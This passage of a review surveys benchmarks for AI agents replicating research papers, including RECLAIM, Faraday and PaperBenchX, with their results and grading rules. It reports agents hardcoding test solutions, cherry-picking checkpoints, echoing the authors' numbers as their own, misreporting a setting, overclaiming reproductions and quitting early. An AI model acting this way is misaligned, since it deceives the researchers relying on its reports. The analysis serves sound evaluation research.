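| ReAct | 79.6% |
| OpenHands | 66.0% |
| Paper2Code | 57.9% |
| DeepCode | 53.3% |
| AutoReproduce | 34.7% |
| PaperRepro | 10.0% |

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, ranging from 3.27% on long-term forecasting to 25.44% on detecting anomalies in time series. Experts who reviewed the code gave it an average of 8.49 out of 10, against 6.23 for AutoReproduce. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because PaperRepro had practised on 191 papers about the same types of task. The gaps for the general coding agents are also so large that many of their programs probably didn't run or were badly broken.

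Li and colleagues then removed one part of PaperRepro at a time:

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommender systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without the comparison with earlier code (relational) | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without the lessons from other replications (collective) | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without the selection of relevant papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
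| Without feedback from running the code (somatic) | 49.55% | 52.33% |

At face value, these results support the view that agents lack information. Without the lessons from other papers, the gap more than tripled, even though the same model could still run and revise its code. The selection of papers matters so much partly because the relational and collective steps both depend on it. Execution feedback had the largest effect, but that effect is the hardest to interpret because an agent can also use the feedback to correct its own mistakes.

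### Learning to fill the gaps by experiment

Another approach is to train an agent to work out the missing details itself. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) points out that authors describe what worked and leave out the failed attempts that led to it. An agent has to rediscover some of what was left out by forming hypotheses and testing them. The technical paper on the same work, also titled *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company trained an agent called Faraday to do this.

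Falck and colleagues first created Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent must reproduce a figure that they removed from a paper. The agent has an hour, internet access and one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 graphics processor. This is often too little for the original experiment, so the agent must also decide how to shrink it without losing its point. They used 242 tasks from machine learning papers for training and kept the other 68, from papers that apply AI to sciences such as weather forecasting and chemistry, for testing.

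Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters. It chooses which experiments to run and can delegate the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B using reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each task, and the training made the behaviour in the better attempts more likely.

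The reward came from an LLM judge. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric would focus on the paper's claims instead of details such as the range of an axis. GPT-5.5 then spent up to ten minutes examining the attempt and comparing it with the original figure. It gave a score from 0 to 1 for each of the following:

- how closely the new figure matched the original
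- how well the result supported the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implemented and tested what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The reward was the average of the five. Later in training, Falck and colleagues averaged three separate judgements to reduce noise, and had the judge estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome. When they removed this step-by-step credit, training collapsed.

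Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks. That figure covers tasks it had trained on, so the test tasks are a fairer comparison. Faraday beat both models on 60% of those, with an average score 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. It also beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks in which Falck and colleagues had changed the dataset or the claim so that remembering the paper would help less.

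Falck and colleagues read the runs in which Faraday had the largest lead. One task came from a paper on LSTMs, a type of network for processing sequences, and the networks at first failed to learn. Faraday's coding tool tried to set the weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 pushed its network towards the expected behaviour and then selected a checkpoint that showed that behaviour.

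Another task came from a paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills in the game Minecraft and applies them to new goals. Faraday had its version learn the skills first, but Claude wrote them into the program, including skills that solved the test goals. In a materials science task, Faraday repeated each training run five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5 did each run only once.

These scores depend on a judge that agrees only modestly with people. On a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), Falck and colleagues found that the judge's agreement with human experts was 0.19, and the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.30. They had chosen tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. In a second study, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' attempts in 29 of 41 rankings, but only on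 tasks where the judge had already given Faraday a clear lead. Faraday was also trained against the same kind of judge that later scored it, so some of its advantage may come from learning how to score well with that judge.

### Whether execution feedback is just better debugging

An agent that learns from running its code may only be fixing its own mistakes. If it builds an array with the wrong shape and corrects it after an error message, it hasn't necessarily recovered anything the paper left out. Under Li and colleagues' definition, this could still count as somatic knowledge. The performance gap makes the problem worse because a program that crashes has a gap of 100%, so fixing one trivial crash can improve the average more than recovering several subtle details.

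The AutoReproduce experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from debugging. When Zhao and colleagues removed both debugging and the later refinement of the code, the gap rose from 31.62% to 88.78%. Yet an LLM judge's score for how well the code matched the paper and the official implementation fell only from 69.97 to 68.32. The system had written much the same method, but most of its programs presumably didn't run. Removing the cited papers affected the gap less but lowered the judge's score to 63.15. These figures suggest that debugging mainly made the code work and that the cited papers supplied details of the method, but they come from one run per paper on only 13 papers.

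PaperRepro's prompt for repairing code includes reference results, so the agent can keep making changes until its score is close to the target. A human replicator can do the same with the numbers in a paper. However, the astronomy study shows how strongly a result can depend on a few choices, and an agent that adjusts these choices to match a number may not have found those used in the original work.

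Debugging can't explain all of the improvement, though. On PaperBench Code-Dev, Zhao and colleagues turned off AutoReproduce's debugging because that test doesn't run the code. Adding the cited papers still raised its score from 44.1% to 48.5%. In the PaperRepro tests, ReAct, OpenHands, DeepCode and AutoReproduce could all run and repair their code, but their gaps were still between 35% and 80%. PaperRepro did much better with lessons from other papers than with execution feedback alone, although some of those lessons were engineering rules that help prevent crashes.

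In AutoReproduce's main test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 15% of the programs didn't run, which accounts for roughly half of the remaining 31.62% gap. The other half came from programs that ran but gave different results from the official code. Unstated choices would produce such differences, but so would mistakes that don't cause an error.

Better debugging probably doesn't explain Faraday's results, because Faraday used the same GPT-5.5 coding agent it was competing against. Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite that agent's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback, but the final version did little better than the original and didn't close the gap with Faraday. On the training tasks, Faraday's lead was largest in the depth of its experiments and in how well it reproduced the paper's claims. It only matched Claude in how faithfully it implemented the methods.

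This doesn't mean that Faraday was better at recovering missing information. In several of Falck and colleagues' examples, the weaker agent had skipped or simplified something that was in the paper, such as the phase in which Voyager learns its skills. Faraday came closer to filling a gap by experiment in the LSTM task, where it had to find a way to make the training work.

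## The view that engineering and checking are the main obstacle

An agent can also fail when it has everything it needs. It may run the wrong experiment, stop too early, or build on faulty code without comparing its results with the paper's. If such mistakes are the main obstacle, filling in a paper's missing details would help less than better engineering and more careful checking.

The best evidence for this view comes from RECLAIM, the benchmark that includes SharpZO. About a third of its papers come with released code, data and a trained model, but the agents failed on most of those.

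### How RECLAIM works

Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each of 100 papers before any agent started. They looked for the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. For 62 of the papers, the agent has to come within 5% of a reported number, unless the paper gives its own tolerance. For most of the others, it has to beat a baseline or reach a threshold.

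The papers fall into three tiers, according to what their authors released:

- **Run (34 papers):** The authors released code, data and trained weights, so the agent only has to run or evaluate them.
- **Retrain (33 papers):** There are no weights, so the agent has to train the model first.
- **Reimplement (33 papers):** There is no code, so the agent has to write the method from the paper. The data is public.

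Each paper has a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor). The budgets total a little over twice what the experiments should need. The agent gets the paper's source files, links to everything the authors released, and the target result. It has to work out from the paper which settings produce that result. Its instructions are to run the authors' scripts where possible, and to check any code it writes against something the authors published.

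A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits each run. It treats the agent's report as unproven and searches the logs for the command that produced each number. It can recompute a result from saved outputs, but unlike PaperBench, the audit doesn't include a clean rerun. It then scores the run from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a reproduction and 6 or 7 as a partial result. An agent that presents a copied or invented number as its own measurement scores 0.

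Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. If their grades are correct, the auditor identified reproductions with an F1 score of 0.82. It is therefore fairly reliable overall but has probably misjudged some runs.

### The results by tier

Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models in the same simple scaffold, with one attempt per paper:

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | Share of budget used |
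|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 26.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 15.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10.4% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18.5% |

The auditor confirmed 73 of the 400 attempted reproductions. The best agent in each tier of papers reproduced 41% of those with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code.

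The agents differed more in how often they reached at least a partial result than in how often they fully reproduced a paper. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark reached at least a partial result on 23 of the 33 papers and MiniMax on 9. They fully reproduced 9 and 5, respectively.

An agent can fail even with all the materials available, as happened in an attempt at a Run-tier paper. The paper introduces TTPL, a method for planning short routes through thousands of cities. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, had to reproduce a route 3.25% longer than the optimum, with an option called MVDF switched off. The authors' script had a bug that made it read the word "False" as true, so the option stayed on. The agent noticed that its results were the same either way and correctly identified the bug. One step later, it wrote that it was running with the option off. It reported its result of 2.86% as a successful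 reproduction, although that is the paper's figure for TTPL with the option on.

### Why the agents failed

After the audits, a language model read the record of each run and gave it one of nine labels for its main outcome or mistake:

| Label | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ran, outside tolerance | The agent followed the right procedure but its number missed the target. | 76 |
| Reproduced | The agent recovered the result. | 72 |
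| Reimplemented but did not check the result | The agent wrote its own version of some or all of the method and never validated it. | 63 |
| Wrong experiment | The agent ran a different experiment from the one the target required. | 46 |
| Wrong artifact measured | The agent tested the wrong trained model, dataset or portion of the data. | 38 |
| Failed before any number was produced | The program worked but the run ended too soon. | 31 |
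| Build and dependency failures | The agent spent most of the run trying to install or compile software. | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | The agent read, downloaded and planned, then stopped. | 13 |
| Echoed a shipped number | The agent's own result missed, so it reported one from the authors' files. | 9 |

Another 28 runs have no label. The seven labels for mistakes cover 223 of the 327 failures, or about two-thirds, and one of the 73 confirmed reproductions, which is labeled "Wrong artifact measured".

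The most common mistake, with 63 cases, was rebuilding a method without checking it. Of these, 38 were in the Reimplement tier, and the other 25 happened even though the authors had released their code.

In one of the annotated runs, MiniMax-M2.7 tried to reproduce a paper on classifying images when some classes have far fewer training examples than others. The paper's method reaches an accuracy of 65.9%, and a standard baseline reaches 61.4%. MiniMax wrote its own versions of both, but its baseline reached only 54.21%. The baseline doesn't use the new method, so the fault was probably in something more basic, such as the data or the training settings. MiniMax kept building on it, and its best attempt at the full method reached 40.82%, below its own baseline.

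The agent had printed the paper's baseline directly above its own, so it had the information it needed to notice the gap. It also had enough compute to investigate, since the experiment needs an estimated 0.11 H100-hours and the budget was 8, but the gap remained when the run ended.

### Stopping early

Failed runs used 29% of their budget on average. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many of the budgets are much larger than the experiments need. SharpZO's experiment needs an estimated 0.07 of its 8 budgeted H100-hours, so an agent could complete it using less than 1% of the budget.

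The 12 papers with the largest budgets have experiments that need about 54 H100-hours each on average, by the benchmark's own estimates. The agents used about 6, so most of them can't have run the full experiment, and only 1 of 48 attempts succeeded. They had enough computing time, but an agent stuck on an installation error can't use it, so low use may be a symptom of other failures.

Some agents simply gave up. On a paper about a reasoning method called SemCoT, MiniMax reached 39% accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems, compared with about 46% in the paper. It considered another full run, which would have used about 2.1 of its remaining 31 H100-hours, but reported the 39% instead. The auditor gave it credit for an honest partial result.

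The instructions may have contributed to this early stopping because they warned agents against unnecessary spending, though they also told agents not to quit while they still had budget and a promising fix to try. Agents often stopped early on PaperBench too, and Salunkhe and colleagues point to the same pattern in MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild a program after seeing only how it behaves. There, 97.4% of runs used less than half of their token budget.

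### What the successful runs did

According to the records, 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%) and 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%) used the authors' own program. Much of this gap exists because Reimplement papers, which have the lowest success rate, have no program to run. Among papers with released code, the share is probably about 97% for successes and between 77% and 89% for failures. Running the authors' program therefore seems to help, but it is far from enough.

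Small trial runs were only somewhat more common in the successes (62%) than in the failures (49%). A program can run without errors in a trial and still not implement the method the paper describes.

Successful agents more often checked that their code did what the paper described. For example, a paper on a method called TAMI sets the parameter gamma to 0.9. The paper's script accepted that value but never passed it to the part of the model that used it, so the model trained with the default of 0.5 without an error message. Muse Spark found the omission by reading the code, fixed it and trained with five seeds. The resulting average precision was 98.90%, compared with 98.89% in the paper.

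DeepSeek found a similar fault in the code for LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models are trained. A setting had been renamed, so the released code never applied the method. DeepSeek discovered this by comparing the code with an older copy in the paper's supplement. It fixed the code and confirmed that the method now changed the model's output before starting the training run.

In both cases, the released code contradicted the paper, as in the discrepancies that Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected. Information may therefore be missing even when code is available. The agents found and resolved the contradictions by checking carefully.

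### What agents claim about their own work

Agents were unreliable judges of their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax claimed 43 and the auditor confirmed 10, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a more extreme case from a 2025 project called EviBound. An agent working from a prompt alone claimed success on all eight tasks, but none passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verification results only when the system required it to pass checks before claiming success.

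### How far the RECLAIM results extend

Salunkhe and colleagues did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini among the four models because of the cost. Better agents would probably do better in the Run tier, judging by their scores on CORE-Bench. Those scores cover only screened papers, but Nadgir and colleagues ran a small experiment on unscreened ones. People working with an agent matched the target in 18 of 25 sessions, compared with 15 of 25 for people working alone. Five of the ten failures among people working alone happened only because they ran out of time.

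RECLAIM's deliberately simple scaffold may have lowered the scores too, as the CORE-Agent scaffold did for GPT-5.4. Hardware was also a factor in five of MiniMax's eight build failures in the Run tier, which involved software packages with no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors.

With only one attempt per paper, small differences between agents mean little. There is also no human baseline. It isn't clear why 76 runs followed the right procedure but missed the target. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, chance or different hardware may have changed the result, or the paper's number may have been wrong.

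Some of the labels are also debatable. For CQ-DINO, a system that detects objects in images, DeepSeek tested the released model and got an average precision of 46.3%, the same as the paper's figure. When the original scoring program ran out of memory, DeepSeek wrote a replacement and confirmed that it gave identical results on 3,000 images. The auditor scored the run 4 out of 10, and its label is "Wrong experiment" because the benchmark's entry describes training the model.

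That seems harsh. The paper is in the Run tier, where agents shouldn't need to train anything, and the benchmark's estimate of 0.64 H100-hours looks far too low for this training. The agent also never saw the part of the entry that specified the experiment. If other runs have similar problems, the table overstates how often agents chose the wrong experiment.

### Whether the fall from 41% to 15% points to missing information

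The same results can also be read as evidence that missing information is the main obstacle. The best rate falls from 41% to 15% when the authors' code is unavailable, and the code contains many of the details that papers omit. On this reading, agents lose more than half of their successes because those details are missing.

The tiers differ in other ways, though. An agent without the code has to write the whole method, so it has many more chances to make mistakes even if the paper is complete. It also has no working program to compare its own with. The tiers also contain different papers. The average Reimplement experiment needs about 19 H100-hours, against about 4 in the Run tier, and agents did worse on papers whose experiments needed more compute.

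Compute probably isn't the main reason for the fall. Retrain experiments need about 12 H100-hours on average, but the four agents together did almost as well on them as on Run papers. Their success rate dropped only when the code was missing. The evidence for individual agents is weaker, because only DeepSeek's success rate fell from each tier to the next. Its drop from Run to Reimplement is statistically significant, but its drop from Run to Retrain isn't.

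*From Reproduction to Replication* introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that gives the agent a paper and its code with some important functions removed. Removing more functions makes the task harder, so the benchmark can vary difficulty without comparing different papers. But each removed function both takes away information and adds code to write, so the results can't separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would describe the missing choices in words and leave the agent to write all the code.

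The failure labels also suggest that unstated details weren't the main obstacle. If they were, many agents should have built the method faithfully and still got the wrong number, but only 15 of the 132 runs in the Reimplement tier ended that way. In 62, the agent either didn't check its code or ran the wrong experiment. Most of the agents still had other things to get right besides the unstated details.

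A missing detail can still be the underlying cause when a run gets one of these labels. Muse Spark tried to reproduce a neural network compression paper that gives a rule for updating the weights. It coded the rule as it understood it, and after two passes through the data the accuracy was 11.8%, barely better than guessing among the ten classes. A standard optimiser reached 83.26%. The agent used that optimiser for the final experiment and claimed success, but the auditor disqualified the run.

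This run is labeled "Wrong experiment", but the problem started when the agent couldn't make the published rule work. Its code multiplied each update by the learning rate twice, which may have made the steps far too small. A specialist might have known to choose a larger rate. The agent was still wrong to substitute another method and call the result a reproduction.

Checking has a similar limit. MiniMax could have seen that its image-classification baseline was seven points too low, but it couldn't have worked out which setting to change from that comparison alone. If the paper omitted that setting, the agent would have needed to find it by experiment or from other papers.

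The causes of failure may also change as agents improve. The two weaker models rebuilt a method without checking it in 43 runs, and the two stronger ones did so in 20. The stronger pair followed the right procedure but missed the target 53 times, against 23 for the weaker pair. Poor engineering and checking seem to be the main obstacle for the agents in RECLAIM, but for better agents, more of the failures may come from missing details or chance. Falck and colleagues, who trained Faraday, also cite evidence that leading agents are proficient at engineering but struggle with many scientific aspects of replication.

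### Making agents keep evidence for every claim

If agents fail because they stop early and don't check their work, a system that forces them to continue and check should help. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes such a system, called Paper-replication. Hans and Bilionis built it after finding that agents working from a prompt alone often reproduced only part of a paper, lost track of what remained, or treated their own progress reports as evidence. Agents could also count a figure copied from the paper as their own result.

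Paper-replication is a set of instructions and programs that works with coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. The agent keeps its records in files, so it can resume after an interruption without relying on its memory of the conversation. It proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the paper's computational claims as separate targets. For each one, it records in advance how it will judge whether its result matches.
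2. It writes out its understanding of the method. If the paper omits a detail, it records the gap, the assumption it will make and how it will test that assumption.
3. It works on one target at a time. A recorder saves every important command and its output, including failed runs.
4. It links each result to the code, settings and passages of the paper behind it, then compares the result with the paper's and adds it to a report.

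For target j, the agent has to assemble a bundle of evidence:

E_j = (ŷ_j, R_j, P_j, C_j, G_j)

Here ŷ_j is the new result, R_j is the record of the run, P_j traces the result to the code and the paper, C_j is the comparison with the published result, and G_j records where the result appears in the report. Programs outside the agent check that the bundle is complete and compare files to detect figures copied directly from the paper.

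The agent can't mark the whole job as complete until it passes a final gate:

complete = V_spec ∧ V_progress ∧ V_report ∧ (every target matched) ∧ (no target in progress) ∧ (report exists)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The three V terms are checks on the description of the method, the evidence for each target, and the report. In the tests, Hans and Bilionis also queued ten follow-up prompts that told the agent to reopen its files and continue if it had stopped before passing the gate.

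They tested the system on four papers that apply machine learning to scientific problems. PINN-I uses neural networks to solve differential equations, and PINN-II uses them to estimate unknown coefficients in such equations. SINDy looks for simple equations that describe how a system changes over time. PIFT estimates physical quantities, such as temperature across a surface, together with their uncertainty. Codex, running GPT-5.4, attempted each paper three times without the authors' code:

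| Paper | Targets in each run | Typical time | Runs replaced by later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIFT | 8, 8, 25 | 2.2 hours | 3 |
| PINN-I | 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 hours | 11 |
| PINN-II | 9, 9, 15 | 6.9 hours | 10 |
| SINDy | 20, 20, 20 | 1.9 hours | 1 |

All twelve attempts passed the final gate, together matching all 158 targets. This result is hard to compare with those in RECLAIM, which look far worse, because the agent chose its own targets and the rules for judging them, while Salunkhe and colleagues fixed both the target and the tolerance in advance.

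Hans and Bilionis therefore applied a stricter test to the claims that involved a single number. They set thresholds based on the accuracy reported in each paper and applied the same ones to every run. Of 39 results, 37 met the threshold. The two that failed were a solution to the Schrödinger equation, with an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and a coefficient in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an error of 16.4% against a threshold of 10%. The agent had marked both as matched under its own rules.

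Results that passed could also vary widely. The error in one PINN-II coefficient was 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014% in the three runs. The agent's standards also varied, and all three runs used the same kind of rule for only 5 of 11 PINN-II claims. For the others, one run might require a number to match while another required only the same general pattern.

The 37 successes out of 39 are still impressive, and the thresholds for success didn't depend on the agent's judgment. They show that an agent can replicate some papers' numerical results without the authors' code. It is harder to say how far this extends to other papers. PINNs and SINDy are well-known methods with many public implementations, so GPT-5.4 had probably seen similar code in training. Bilionis also co-wrote the PIFT paper, and may have found it easier than an outsider would to judge whether the replication was sound.

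### Whether enforced checks improve the results

Hans and Bilionis didn't run the same agent without their workflow, so they can't say how much of the agent's success came from the checks. GPT-5.4 might have done nearly as well with a simple prompt and repeated reminders to continue.

*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports a small controlled comparison on a different task. Of 16 agents searching for new materials, eight had to pass enforced checks. All eight recalculated their main numbers from saved data, while only one of the unchecked agents did. Much of this difference was compliance, since the checks explicitly required the recalculation.

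The experiment found no improvement in the validity of the agents' conclusions, but it had little chance of finding one because fifteen of the sixteen agents named the same entry. The unchecked agents did more exploratory work, such as modifying structures and trying to disprove their own claims, with 17 instances against 10. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, but an agent on a fixed budget that has to spend more time checking may have less left for investigating.

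## The view that scores depend mainly on how partial work is graded

Most replication attempts get some parts of a paper right and others wrong, and each benchmark scores this partial work differently. A third view is that these grading rules affect agents' scores more than missing information or weak engineering does. The same attempt may score low under a strict rule and high under one that leaves out the hardest part of the work.

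### One attempt, several scores

The numbers in this example are invented. A rubric gives 40% of its weight to code, 30% to execution and 30% to results. Attempt A passes 80% of the code criteria, 50% of the execution criteria and 10% of the result criteria. Its weighted average is:

0.4 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 50%

The same attempt would score 80% on a benchmark that grades only code and 10% on one that grades only results. It would fail on a benchmark that requires more than 90%.

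The rule can also change which of two attempts looks better. Suppose attempt B passes 60% of the code criteria, 50% of the execution criteria and 40% of the result criteria:

| Grading rule | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 80% | 60% |
| Weights of 60, 20 and 20% | 60% | 54% |
| Weights of 40, 30 and 30% | 50% | 51% |
| Results only | 10% | 40% |
| More than 90% required | Fail | Fail |

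A researcher would learn more from B about whether the paper's findings hold up, but might prefer A if they want draft code to build on.

### Grading code without running it

PaperBench Code-Dev shows the same effect in real data. Starace and colleagues made this variant for researchers who can't afford the full benchmark. It needs no GPU, and grading a submission costs about $10 instead of $66. With the same scaffold and the same 20 papers, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The Code-Dev score was higher because the variant drops the execution and result criteria that had lowered o1's full score, not because o1 wrote better code.

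A Code-Dev score is also a weak guide to the full score. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was 0.48, which means that one accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other. Some correlation is almost inevitable, since code development criteria carry much of the weight in the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues fitted this line to the scores:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

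Based on the line, Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 47% on the full benchmark. That estimate isn't reliable, because the line is based on a 2024 model that rarely got its experiments to run. A newer agent could do much better.

The choice of criteria also affected the ranking in 2025. With the BasicAgent scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than o1 on code development but lower on execution.

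Researchers often use Code-Dev in place of the full benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of it because of the cost and stops each agent after an hour. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCode*, used it to compare their coding system with the human experts from the PaperBench study. On the three papers the experts had attempted, DeepCode averaged 75.9% and the experts' best attempts averaged 72.4%. The *DeepCode* abstract describes this as surpassing human experts "on key reproduction metrics".

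Both figures cover only the code development criteria, and the 3.5-point difference is smaller than DeepCode's 4.5-point margin of error. The judge may also have graded the experts' code more harshly. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that every judge model it tested underestimated the correctness of code written by people. However, the experts' figure is the best of three attempts, while DeepCode's is an average.

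DeepCode looked much weaker when Li and colleagues ran its programs in their PaperRepro tests, where its average gap to the official code was 53.3%. The tests used different papers, and a few crashes could account for much of the gap, but a high score for code that looks right doesn't guarantee a good replication.

Two tests that grade code without running it can also give the same scaffold different scores. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides 30 papers from 2025 conferences into 1,491 claims about the implementation, such as a batch size or a step in an algorithm. A judge scores each claim from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, averaged 0.301. PaperCoder had scored 51.1% on Code-Dev, though with different papers and probably a different model.

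The average score on SA-Bench was 0.221, but a pass/fail rule that accepted only completely faithful implementations would have cut it by at least half. The judge gave a zero in 39% of cases and at least 0.25 in the rest, so at most about 10% of the claims can have received full marks.

### PaperBenchX

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports both an average score and a full-reproduction rate for the same attempts. Its 93 tasks come from electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology, and robotics and embodied AI. Only the robotics tasks are close to machine learning, so the results are indirect evidence about replicating machine learning papers. Most of the other tasks depend on specialised scientific software, and a mistake in the physics can ruin a result even if the program runs without errors.

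For each task, an expert chose a claim from a published paper and built a private replication to show that the task was possible. The agent receives the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the necessary software. It has 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7. As in PaperBench, only evidence from a clean rerun of its submission counts, and the rerun has no network access.

The rubrics contain 3,168 criteria, with a median of 38 per task. Each criterion belongs to one of three stages:

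- **Modelling:** The agent sets up the right scientific model, with the right assumptions and parameters.
- **Execution:** The simulation or analysis runs to completion and produces the required records.
- **Validation:** The agent analyses the output correctly, and the numbers support the paper's claim.

Ordinary programs check whatever they can test directly, such as units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the rest. An agent's partial score is its average score over the 93 tasks, and its full rate is the share of tasks on which it scores more than 90%.

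| Agent | Partial score | Full rate | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11.8% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7.5% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
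| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5.4% | 64.4% | 61.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 7.5% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7.5% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest partial score, 59.08%, and fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers. Its work looks good by its modelling score, mediocre by its partial score and poor by its full rate. Qwen3.8-Max's results varied even more across benchmarks, from 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev to a partial score of 46.8% and a full rate of 5.4% on PaperBenchX. Differences between the papers presumably explain some of this variation.

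On PaperBenchX, the grading rule affects agents' absolute scores much more than their ranking. The top four agents are in the same order whether ranked by partial scores or by the number of papers fully reproduced. Across all ten agents, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, four agents fully reproduced seven papers each, although their partial scores ranged from 40.8% to 52.5%.

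The weights of the three stages matter less than the 90% bar. Judging from the averages, validation carries about two-thirds of the weight. With the weights from the invented example (40% for modelling and 30% each for execution and validation), GPT-6 Astra's partial score would rise only to about 66%.

The rule for refusals also affects the scores in the table. Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks and Fable 5 refused 13. Wu and colleagues gave those tasks to Opus 5 and counted its scores, so the figures for both Fable models are partly Opus 5's. Counting refusals as zero would have lowered those figures.

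Grading can't explain all of the failures, however. The agents made 930 attempts, and on 71 of the 93 tasks no agent passed. In 304 attempts, the agents scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but the average validation score for these attempts was 58%, and only 53 of them passed the 90% bar. In many of these 304 attempts, the agents built and ran most of the experiment, and a more lenient grading rule would have given them more credit, but they still wouldn't have recovered the result.

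Partial credit can hide a failure to reproduce a paper's central result. On a task about an eight-element smartphone antenna, GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Opus 5 scored 41.3%. Both ran real simulations and matched some of the paper's secondary measurements, such as how well the elements were isolated from one another, but neither reproduced the central result, which concerned how little power the antenna reflects at its operating frequency.

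### Thresholds and averages

A high bar can hide steady progress and then make it look sudden. Suppose a task has 38 equally weighted criteria, and an agent has the same independent chance of passing each one. It must pass at least 35 to score more than 90%:

| Chance of passing each criterion | Chance of scoring more than 90% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 95% | 88% |

From the first row to the second, the average score rises by 10 points and the full rate by 42. Someone who saw only the full rates might conclude that the agent had gained a new ability.

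An agent's results on the grading criteria for a paper are correlated. If they were independent, an agent with an average score of 59% would almost never fully reproduce a paper, but GPT-6 Astra did so 13 times because its successes were concentrated on certain tasks. The agents' average scores ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% on computational materials science, so a different mix of fields would change both the average score and the share of papers fully reproduced.

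The standard for a correct result also differs between benchmarks. RECLAIM usually requires one number within 5% of the paper's. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which covers astrophysics, uses tolerances set by the papers' authors and gives credit for a task only if every value is correct. It then averages the task scores for each paper, so a paper can still receive partial credit.

How a study grades complete failures can matter as much as where it sets the threshold for success. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a test on social science papers, grades each reproduced number from A to F. An A usually requires a difference of less than 2%, and a B less than 20%. The main grade for each paper leaves out items that received an F, so an agent can get a higher grade by failing an item completely than by doing badly on it. The study also reports grades that include the failures, and the combination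 of model and scaffold that performs best depends on whether they are included.

### How accurate the judges are

A rubric's scores are only as reliable as the judge that applies it. Starace and colleagues tested their judge with JudgeEval, a collection of partial replications of five papers. They wrote some of these from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. They graded every leaf criterion by hand and compared each model's grades with their own.

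OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 scored only slightly higher, at 0.84, and cost $830 per paper instead of $66. RECLAIM's auditor had a similar F1 score of 0.82, but for verdicts on whole runs.

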